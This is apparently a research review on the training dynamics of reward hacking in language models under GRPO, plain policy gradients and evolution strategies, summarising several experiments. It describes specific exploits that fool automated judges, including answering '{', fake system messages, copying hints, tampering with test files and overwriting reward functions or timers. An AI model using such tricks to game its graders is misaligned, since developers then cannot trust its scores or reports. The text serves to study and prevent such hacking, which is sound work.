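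When every behaviour starts out common, reward quickly decides the outcome. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name it used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. Both characters were easy to reach, so the higher reward was enough to predict which one the model would adopt.

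### What sampling changes

In the replicator equation, any positive share can grow, even a billionth, but real training works from samples. Suppose a run makes 300 updates with 256 samples each, for a total of 76,800. If the probability of the rare exploit stays near one in a billion, the chance that any sample contains it is about 1 in 13,000. The same run would contain about 77 samples of the common exploit even if training never made it more frequent. So the optimizer almost certainly never receives a reward of 1.0 and the rare exploit never takes over. Learning the common exploit might make the rare one more likely if the two are similar, but the rewards can't directly reinforce the rare one until it appears in a sample.

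*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives an extreme version of this limit for GRPO. In its model, a kind of answer with a starting probability of exactly zero can never appear. A starting probability of one in a billion is nearly the same as zero for a run of 76,800 samples.

An optimizer that learns from samples also faces a tradeoff between speed and certainty of reaching the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain softmax gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, at any constant learning rate, when it learns from samples and chooses from a fixed list of actions. But *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that an optimizer learning from its own samples can have this guarantee only if it is slow to commit to inferior actions.

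Suppose an optimizer has sampled only the common exploit so far, and each update halves its chance of sampling anything else. If those chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1 over an endless run, and the optimizer has a real chance of never sampling another behaviour. If they shrink only as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and other behaviours eventually appear. A fast optimizer can therefore lock in an exploit that a slower one would have abandoned, though the slower one would perhaps take longer than anyone would wait.

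### Why plain gradients take so much longer

The plain softmax gradient keeps the factor pᵢ that the natural gradient cancels. With just two behaviours, a reward gap of Δ and probability p for the better one, the two methods give

natural gradient: dp/dt = Δ·p(1 − p)

plain gradient: dp/dt = 2Δ·p²(1 − p)².

While the better behaviour's probability p is small, the natural gradient multiplies p by a constant factor per unit of time, so the time the behaviour needs to become common grows like ln(1/p). The plain gradient reduces 1/p at a constant rate, so the time grows like 1/p. With a gap of 0.1, the natural gradient takes t ≈ 69 to raise the probability from one in a thousand to one half, and t ≈ 207 to raise it from one in a billion. The plain gradient takes about 5,000 and 5 billion. A different learning rate would rescale these times, but starting from one in a billion instead of one in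 a thousand would still take a million times as long under the plain gradient and only three times as long under the natural one.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy initially chooses the worst action with 94 percent probability. When the best action started at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, about 100 updates brought the policy close to the optimum. With those two starting probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), the same researchers proved that, for any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies from which plain policy gradient needs at least C/p updates to get away from an inferior action. Here p is the starting probability of the best action and C is a constant. The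 result uses exact gradients, so sampling does not cause the delay.

The plain gradient can initially make an exploit less likely, even when its reward is above average. At the start of the example with four behaviours, the average reward is about 0.72, and the common exploit earns well above that. Its probability grows at 18 percent per unit of time under the replicator equation but initially shrinks at 5.7 percent under the plain gradient. The exploit's logit does rise, but the intended behaviour is so much more frequent that its logit rises about 400 times faster. Because a softmax converts logits into shares of a fixed total, the exploit's share falls.

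GRPO falls between the two. Rad and colleagues treat answers as either right or wrong and average over many samples. With an error-free checker, the probability g of a right answer grows at a rate proportional to g^(3/2)·(1 − g)^(3/2), so the start-up time grows like 1/√g. GRPO differs because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare, so each success counts for more.

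This division also discards information about how much the rewards differ. If one answer in a group of 16 uses an exploit and the other 15 all earn the same lower reward, the exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether its reward is higher by 0.2 or by 0.001. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare exploit once it samples one, even if the exploit earns barely more than honest work.

Rad and colleagues also have a result that favours the optimum explanation. They let the checker make random errors and found that, in their theoretical model, wrong answers die out whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The errors then affect how long learning takes but not where it ends. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python code, accuracy rose on one side of the predicted boundary and fell on the other. However, their theoretical model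 assumes the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. An exploit is a wrong answer that the checker accepts unusually often, and an average over all wrong answers can hide it.

### When an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward

Many checkers only accept or reject, so an exploit can at best tie with a correct answer. Under the replicator equation, two behaviours with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the plain softmax gradient, when choosing between fixed policies, instead steadily increases the ratio of the more common to the less common among policies tied for the maximum reward. It drives the probability of every policy below that maximum towards zero.

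*Verifier Errors in RLVR* applies this kind of analysis directly to reward hacking. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check such as a set of tests supplies the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide answers into correct ones, hacks that the check wrongly accepts, and rejected ones. Let p be the probability of acceptance and q the share of hacks among accepted answers. Correctness is then p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

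(1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The first term is the gain from more frequent acceptance and the second is the loss from accepted answers turning into hacks. The paper's first proposition covers training that follows the exact gradient of a fixed checker's reward. In such a run, there are two moments between which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some point.

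A second proposition concerns when the hacked share grows. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. In the simplest softmax model, with one answer of each type, this happens exactly when hacks are more common than correct answers. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with the share of hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself.

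Moya and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems where the checker initially accepted two-thirds of answers and only the share of hacks among those accepted answers varied. When hacks started as half of the accepted answers, correctness fell throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it rose for the whole recorded period. The checker rewarded hacks and correct answers equally in all three cases. In the 30 percent case, hacks gained while they were still a minority, which can't happen in the simplest model but can when different answers share parameters.

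They then used GRPO to train a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose earlier digits contained at least one error, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the checker with a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with only 320 sampled answers per run. On average over five runs, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in each of the five runs, and in five more from a different fine-tuning mixture.

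The reward maximum can't explain this agreement, since a model that always answered correctly would have had 100 percent acceptance. The starting probabilities explain it better, but only partly. Hacks began at 39.1 percent of all answers and correct answers at 30.5 percent. If the simplest softmax model starts from these proportions and runs until acceptance reaches 99.4 percent, hacks make up about 72 percent of accepted answers, compared with 97.8 percent in the actual runs. Some of the difference is probably because copying a hint is a single habit that works on every prompt, while a correct answer requires six separate replacements. Because the researchers planted the hack through fine-tuning, we can't tell from these runs how often a model would discover it unaided.

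A modified version of the same training illustrates the point about the maximum more clearly. Moya and colleagues checked whether accepted answers were correct and added a correction that pushed the model away from hacks while trying to leave acceptance unchanged. Starting from the same model and using the same number of sampled answers, this version reached 98.9 percent acceptance and 97.2 percent correctness. The two methods ended within a percentage point of each other in proxy reward, but the resulting models behaved almost entirely differently.

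## Exploration: how often an exploit is sampled and rewarded

Moya and colleagues taught their model to copy hints before reinforcement learning began. An optimizer without that help has to come across an exploit by itself. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why this matters for policy gradient methods, where reward strengthens whatever led to it.

One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot would get more reward by pressing the button itself, but it has never done so, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. Turner also argued that the convergence theorems don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

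By 2025 language models were exploiting their scorers so often that people asked Turner whether this refuted him. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test outputs into its program. In reward optimization, it seeks reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function. Turner had only doubted that training would produce reward optimizers, and he regards nearly everything observed so far as specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model nudged step by step towards changing its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

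So Turner's essay doesn't imply that exploits will be rare. Only its premise about exploration bears on shared exploits, and he has since weakened that premise for language models. In 2022 he thought that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so there are no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. He now accepts that pretrained models already have that concept when this training starts.

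Commenters on the 2025 post disagreed about how much the difficulty of exploration protects against exploits. One thought that a model in a production training system would find it really difficult to explore its way into overwriting its own reward. Another found it quite plausible that a model would do so, since many people would try stimulating their own reward circuits if they could do it reliably. A third pointed out that models such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes do strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as these seem to count as solving the task. Commenters also disagreed about a model that overwrote a timer when told to minimize running time. One reply classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function. This distinction matters for Turner's claim about motives but not for exploration, because overwriting a timer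 is an exploit either way and training can't reward it until a model does it.

How models come to use exploits may be changing. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes earlier systems as stumbling on exploits, and recent ones as often reasoning about how they are evaluated and acting on it. Researchers also affect exploration through their choice of optimizer. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claims about agents but says that capabilities researchers do pursue reward. If they keep replacing methods that explore poorly, their next method may sample an exploit that the current one never does.

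### Exposure tested by planting exploits

Exposure is the rate at which a model produces an exploit multiplied by the rate at which the scorer rewards it. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is the most careful test of it so far. They measured the first rate, propensity, by sampling the starting model 4,000 times. For the second, they used each judge's false-positive rate, the share of 471 mathematics problems on which it accepted a pattern such as "{" as a correct answer. Training sampled 256 answers per step, so 256 times the exposure is the expected number of rewarded copies per step at the start.

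Without intervention, the model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 copies per step. The team therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They divided the patterns into three groups and rotated the rates among them, so that each pattern appeared at each rate once across three starting models. The judges stayed the same throughout, so if the first exploit depended only on what the judge rewards, rotating the rates would not change it.

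The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three starting models, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. None of the controls exploited its judge within 300 steps, whereas all three runs with planted patterns and the same judge and problems did. Ranking exploits by propensity alone correctly identified the first one in only 2 of the 12 runs that had one, compared with 6 for the false-positive rate and all 12 for exposure, which is the product of the two. In five of the 12, the first exploit ranked highest on exposure but not on either factor.

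Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Because this was such a large share, Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests, each with only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of the factors that make up exposure. The table shows propensity times false-positive rate for both patterns. An "empty proof" only asserts that theorems prove the answer correct, and a "false authority" credits the answer to advanced algorithms.

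| First exploit | Other planted pattern | Onset of first exploit | Onset of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, 2.1% × 61% | Empty proof, 0.6% × 90% | step 60 | none |
| False authority, 2.2% × 61% | Empty proof, 0.4% × 90% | step 50 | step 70 |
| "{", 2.5% × 69% | "Thought process:", 0.7% × 86% | step 40 | step 50 |
| "{", 2.6% × 69% | "Thought process:", 0.6% × 86% | step 40 | step 170 |
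| Empty proof, 1.4% × 90% | Fake system message, 1.9% × 30% | step 60 | none |
| Empty proof, 1.6% × 90% | Fake system message, 2.0% × 30% | step 50 | none |

Exposure named the first exploit every time. The false-positive rate would have got the top four rows wrong, and propensity the bottom two.

With one of the further judges, a highly rewarded exploit didn't spread. The judge accepted "{" on 84.7 percent of problems, while the original model solved about 17 percent of the hard ones, so always answering "{" would have received roughly five times as much reward as honest attempts. The team planted "{" at a rate of 0.3 percent and predicted no exploitation, and there was none in 300 steps.

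The false-positive rate is better at separating patterns that become exploits at all from those that don't. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one about 97 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the false-positive rate and 85 percent for propensity. The false-positive rate does well partly because judges almost never accept many of the patterns. A developer who audited only the judge would get a decent list of likely exploits but would often rank them in the wrong order.

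She might also patch the wrong exploit. In four further runs, the team used a rule to reject one pattern in each run. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate left the first exploit unchanged in both runs that tried it. Blocking the first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern took its place.

Exposure named the first exploit in three of those four runs. Its failure is informative. The predicted pattern was a fake system message that the judge accepted 30 percent of the time, but the judge already accepted 26 percent of all the model's answers, so the message earned hardly more than average. A better score subtracts the average acceptance rate q₀:

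propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Apart from the square root, this is the initial growth rate in the replicator equation. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99 percent of the time in the core runs, although it too missed the winner of the fourth patched run.

Average acceptance also helps explain why exploits took hold only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit gets an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem but only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time is well above average on hard problems but below average on easy ones, where training makes it rarer. Some patterns on easy problems started with more than nine rewarded copies per step and still didn't spread,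 while the hard-problem pattern that spread from the fewest started with only 1.92. The two sets of problems also differed in their sources, so difficulty may not be the whole reason.

### Later takeovers

In six of these runs, including three in the table, another pattern had its own onset after the first exploit's. Exposure at the start would not have predicted these later onsets. The three later patterns in the table began at 0.9 to 1.5 rewarded copies per step, fewer than any first exploit did.

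Lyu and colleagues attribute the takeovers to the rising average acceptance rate. At the start, a pattern only has to exceed an average of about 21 percent. Both "{" and "Thought process:" do so easily, but "{" is rewarded more often because the model writes it more often. Once "{" appears in most answers, the average approaches its own acceptance rate of 69 percent, and it stops spreading. "Thought process:", at 86 percent, is still above average and keeps spreading. By step 300, it had replaced "{" in both runs.

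In all six runs, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the one it replaced, which favours the optimum explanation. If takeovers were equally likely in either direction, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. Someone who saw only the end of these runs could have explained most of them without knowing anything about the starting model.

The top row of the table is the exception. The judge accepted the empty proof 90 percent of the time and the false authority only 61 percent, but the empty proof had dropped out of the model's answers, and the false authority remained the main exploit in the run. An exploit can take over only if the model still produces it after a rival's early success. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) simulates two kinds of answer that start out equally common and earn the same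 reward. They would stay equally common with unlimited samples, but with finite samples one becomes more common than the other. The gap is generally larger when the groups of samples are smaller, and a kind that becomes rare seldom recovers. Lyu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, the smallest group size in that simulation.

### How long rare exploits take

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studies much simpler exploits. The company had a one-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

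| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories have it | Steps by the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 38 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 53 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 97 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when its run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe and that rare exploits just take longer to learn. The data support this for the words it tested, but those words weren't very rare. At 0.16 percent, "Tuesday" appears about once every five steps even before training makes it more common. A one-in-a-billion word would almost certainly never have appeared during the run. The starting frequencies are also rough. They match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 hits in 640 stories, so the figure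 for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues. In Prime Intellect's runs, the delay falls roughly logarithmically once the starting frequency is above 1 percent, by three to five steps for each doubling of that frequency. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the delay is nearly proportional to 1/exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the delay (their fitted slope on a log-log plot is −1.03). Prime Intellect's scorer always rewarded the planted word, so exposure and propensity were the same in its runs, and a gap between them can't explain the conflict.

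A more likely reason is where each team stops the clock. Lyu and colleagues stop it when an exploit's share has risen by five percentage points. Until then, the winners in the main runs collected rewards at just 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. They needed between 234 and 804 rewarded answers, and the time it takes to collect a given number at a nearly constant rate is inversely proportional to that rate. Prime Intellect waits until half of all stories contain the word, which adds a takeoff phase that may last about as long for every word. A formula with both parts is

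steps ≈ 9 + 14 / (starting frequency in percent).

Fitting its two constants to "Forgotten" and "Midnight" alone gives the values in the last column of the table (calculated without rounding). These are within about eight steps of the results for "Ocean" and "Copper" and close to the likely result for "Tuesday". This is only a rough check on single runs, but it suggests that Prime Intellect's data contain the same inverse relationship. The takeoff phase hides the relationship when the word is common. The curve appears to steepen below 1 percent, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening there. A fivefold drop in frequency from "Forgotten" to "Midnight" adds 7 steps, and a further fivefold drop to "Copper" adds 27.

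The data of Lyu and colleagues can't determine the exact law either. Their first exploits started at between 2 and about 11 rewarded copies per step, and individual onsets typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.5. Over such a narrow range, a logarithmic curve would fit almost as well.

The number of rewards needed differs much more. The inverse part of the formula corresponds to only about 18 rewarded stories, versus hundreds of answers for Lyu and colleagues. Prime Intellect's learning rate was nominally 100 times higher, all its stories came from one prompt, and no other reward competed with the word. The lack of competing rewards matters for methods that, like GRPO, divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a GRPO update scales with this standard deviation, while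 in Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, it scales with the square. The division therefore helps a rare exploit most when nothing else earns a reward. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, correct answers kept the standard deviation well above zero, so the division helped their patterns less.

Rewarding the word "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. "Iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, apparently because the model had moved to a kind of adventure story in which a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, had almost no such effect. Turner's premise needs qualifying for neural networks, because rewarding one behaviour can also make others more likely, including ones the model has never produced.

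### Competition from the intended task

In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect hid a reward for the word "silver" behind a visible task, a short text on a topic such as the benefits of exercise that had to pass several checks. The total reward was a weighted average of the two. How soon half the texts contained "silver" depended on the visible task:

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
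|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Average over all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

In every row, the best possible text passes the checks and contains "silver", so the reward maximum can't explain why one run took twice as long as another. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for influence over the update. If the task is so easy or so hard that every text in a batch gets the same visible score, only the word "silver" makes one text's reward higher than another's. Adding a check that banned the letter "v", and therefore "silver", helped the exploit because the check made the visible score harder to raise.

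An easy task thus left the model open to the exploit here but protected it in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, probably because their exploits replaced a correct answer, whereas "silver" is added to one. A model that already solves a problem gains little by writing "{" instead of the answer. It can still gain by adding "silver" to a text that passes all the checks, and has no other way to improve once its visible score is perfect.

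### The same exploit under different training recipes

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could write its own test function, and the scorer accepted a program that passed either this function or the real tests. In the other, a program only had to handle the examples in the problem statement. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

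Across Deng and colleagues' runs, a higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. This does not necessarily count against exposure, because the runs also differed in their problems, learning rate and number of samples. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, where all of these were the same. Deng and colleagues' hacking rate is also only a rough measure of exposure, because it includes failed attempts and correct programs that came with a suspiciously weak test function.

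Even with the same starting model, the hack's onset shifted when Deng and colleagues changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem could make onset earlier, as expected if the model has to find the hack by chance. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hack.

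*SimHack* describes a simulator of the same name that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each problem. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then updates them using effects learned from real runs, such as how a rewarded hack on one problem changes the chance of hacking the others. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger one under eight new recipes with an average error of 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5 percent, which shows how much onset varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. One recipe contributed an error of zero to both averages, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the evaluation recorded the final step as the onset for all of them.

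SimHack's main addition to the account of exposure is that an exploit can spread from one problem to another. In the environment with visible examples, many of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, yet they came to dominate, plausibly because listing the outputs, like copying hints in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, is a single method that works on every problem. A reward for it on one problem therefore makes it more likely on the next. Counting copies of an exploit separately for each problem would miss this effect.

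Two other experiments also find that starting frequency is an incomplete explanation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed bonus to a judge's score for a particular habit, such as self-praise or the use of certain words. The bonus was the same size for each habit, but hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier for habits that already tended to accompany good answers, perhaps because the reward for good answers strengthened them too. Two of the eight combinations produced no hacking, which they attribute to the habits being rare. With only six onsets, it is hard to separate the effect of a habit's association with good answers from the effect of its frequency.

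*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures models partway through training. Some hacked less than 5 percent of the time but scored high when the researchers probed them directly on examples of hacks. Twenty steps later, these models hacked 37 percent of the time. Models that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had low probe scores reached only 25 percent. A model can therefore be close to exploiting its scorer while ordinary sampling still produces few exploits.

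### Whether a delay counts against the optimum explanation

Deng and colleagues also used their simulator to choose among ways of ordering the same problems. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with the four orderings they chose than with four standard ones, and the models were slightly better at writing correct programs before onset. The scorer, its loopholes and the maximum reward were the same for all eight orderings, so the optimum explanation can't account for the delay. The delay doesn't refute that explanation, though, because the explanation only predicts where a search ends.

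*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) captures the optimum theorist's view of such measures by calling the intended behaviour "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts only until something pushes the system over a barrier into a more stable one. On this view, a better training recipe raises the barrier, but the higher-scoring exploit is still on the other side.

Evidence against the optimum explanation would have to come from searches that stop improving while a better-scoring exploit is available. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. Its models solved arithmetic puzzles in code and could pass either by finding the answer or by tampering with the files. Of eight models trained without fine-tuning first, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10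 or 20 percent showed tampering, and trained them with GRPO. All three started tampering sooner when more of the examples showed it. One model ended up tampering about 80 percent of the time regardless of the share of tampering examples, so for that model the share affected only the speed, which fits the optimum explanation. The other two levelled off at 19 and 40 percent when 5 percent of the examples showed tampering, and at roughly 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent did.

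Even those lower plateaus are ambiguous, because a correct solution earned as much reward as tampering, and a model that tampers less may be solving more puzzles. The plateaus would count against the optimum explanation only if the models could earn more reward by tampering more, yet stayed at the same level as training continued.

In practice training stops, so a long enough delay changes the outcome. Deng and colleagues lowered the learning rate throughout each run, so a model that was still honest near the end had little chance to change. The controls of Lyu and colleagues show that a rare exploit may need much longer training. If the relationship they fitted between exposure and onset holds at the model's natural rate of fewer than 0.03 rewarded copies per step, onset would take more than 10,000 steps, but they stopped training after 300.

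## Parameterization: which behaviours a search can express and find

Exposure predicts GRPO's exploits well because GRPO finds behaviours by sampling answers from the model. Prompt search, by contrast, can reach an exploit by adding a sentence to the instructions, even if the model almost never used the exploit under the original instructions. An evolution strategy can reach one by randomly changing the weights. For these optimizers, an exploit's starting frequency may poorly predict how soon they find it.

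Comparing such optimizers requires knowing which policies each can express, which of those its search finds, and how far the search moves from the starting model. Wahi treats these as separate questions and argues that the common view that more expressive optimizers hack more severely is right about only some of them.

### What a larger class adds

The gap of a policy π is its average proxy reward minus its average intended reward, g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), with both rewards on the same scale. Wahi proves that if class B contains every policy in class A, the largest gap in B is at least as large as the largest gap in A. This follows directly, because any policy with the largest gap in A is also in B.

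This holds only when one class contains the other, and training the weights does not necessarily let a network reproduce everything that a prompt or best-of-n could make it do. Also, the policy with the largest gap between proxy and intended reward may not be the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the available prompts can produce either ordinary work, which scores 0.6 on both rewards, or an exploit with a proxy reward of 0.9 and an intended reward of 0.2. The exploit has both the largest gap, 0.7, and the highest proxy reward. Now suppose that weight training can produce both of these and also flawless work, which scores 1.0 on both rewards. The largest gap is still 0.7, but the flawless work now has the highest proxy reward. Under the optimum explanation, the larger class should therefore lead to less hacking here, provided the search finds the flawless policy.

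When an evolution strategy and GRPO both adjust all the weights of the same network, they have the same class, largest gap and reward maximum. If only one of them exploits the scorer, the difference must come from how they search.

### How far the search moves

People often use KL divergence from the starting model as a rough measure of how much hacking to expect. Wahi gives a small counterexample. A model chooses among three outputs with equal probability. None has any intended reward, but the scorer mistakenly gives the second output a reward of 1, so a policy's gap is the probability of that output. One optimizer can either leave the model alone or move it to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another can leave it alone or move it to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first optimizer's move has a KL divergence of 0.280, about 20 times the 0.013 of the second optimizer's move, but it makes the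 wrongly rewarded output less likely. The largest gap available to the first optimizer is therefore 0.33, which it gets by leaving the model alone, while the second optimizer can reach 0.40.

The same thing can happen with a single optimizer. Wahi's model with five outputs represents prompt search as a restricted optimizer that can only shift probability up or down a fixed ordering of the outputs, by a limited amount. When the scorer overrates two rare outputs, this optimizer ends at a KL divergence of about 1.2 from its starting distribution, and the average intended reward rises from 0.31 to 0.60. When the scorer overrates the most common output, the KL divergence is only about 0.44, but the intended reward falls to 0.04.

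Distance does limit how much the gap can change. If the scorer's error on individual outputs varies over a range of width M, a move with KL divergence d changes the gap by at most

M·√(d/2).

In the three-output example, this bound allows the second optimizer to raise the gap by up to 0.08, and the actual increase is 0.07. But the bound is useless once d reaches 2, because it then allows a change of M, the largest any policy could produce. For best-of-n, the limit on d grows roughly as log n and passes 2 at 20 draws. Beyond about that number, KL divergence alone gives no guarantee about the gap.

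Best-of-n's search method restricts exploits much more tightly than a KL limit alone. It can't return an output more than n times as often as the model produces it, so if the model produces an exploit with a probability of one in a billion, best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns it at most one time in a million. A policy that could place its probability anywhere could use the exploit 31 percent of the time, about 300,000 times as often, without exceeding the KL limit for 1,000 draws.

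With prompts, developers often limit the wrong quantity, such as the prompt's length or the number of edits. As Wahi notes, one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a long addition can change it very little. A cap on edits makes a prompt easier to review but doesn't bound the KL divergence, so the formula above offers no protection unless someone also measures how the model's outputs changed.

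### What an evolution strategy maximizes

An evolution strategy and GRPO may have the same reward maximum, but they don't climb towards the same quantity. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the evolution strategy tries to increase

average of Ĵ(θ + σε) over random noise ε,

where σ is the size of the noise. This is the average proxy reward of a cloud of noisy copies centred on θ. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, pointed out that many people took the method for a crude way to estimate the ordinary gradient. That is a fair description when σ is tiny. With larger noise, the method prefers parameters that still work after random changes, and because σ is fixed, the cloud can't shrink to fit a narrow peak.

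In a simple example, a policy has one parameter and its reward has two separate bell-shaped peaks. The exploit's peak has height 1.0 and width 0.1, and the intended behaviour's peak has height 0.8 and width 1. If parameter values are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on a peak of height h and width w, their average reward is h·w/√(w² + σ²).

| Peak | Reward at the top | Cloud average, σ = 0.05 | Cloud average, σ = 0.3 |
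|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit (narrow) | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Intended behaviour (broad) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The exploit is still better with the smaller noise but much worse with the larger noise. The order switches at σ ≈ 0.076. If the policy had ten parameters and the peaks had the same widths in each, noise of only 0.021 would switch the order, because a copy would lose reward for missing the top of the peak in any of the ten parameters.

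Lehman and colleagues tested this on invented landscapes with two parameters. On a ridge that rose steadily but became narrower, gradient ascent climbed to the end, while an evolution strategy with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its copies fell off the sides. Noise helped on a slope dotted with small local peaks, where gradient ascent got stuck on the first peak but an evolution strategy with σ = 0.16 passed over them and reached the highest region. With σ = 0.18, it also crossed a gap where the reward was zero. So if low-reward policies separate honest work from an exploit, an evolution strategy might find the exploit more easily than a method that follows the local gradient.

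They also trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a reinforcement learning method called TRPO (trust region policy optimization). They chose models with about the same score, added noise of the size that the evolution strategy had used in training, and measured how much reward each model kept. All the models had learned to walk, but those trained with the evolution strategy tolerated the noise better, keeping significantly more of their reward than the others.

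None of these experiments involved an exploit, so they suggest that evolution strategies hack less only if exploits occupy sharper peaks in parameter space than the intended behaviour does. Nothing in the definition of an exploit makes this true. An exploit such as always giving the same meaningless answer seems simple, and it might survive more noise than the ability to do arithmetic.

### The conciseness experiment

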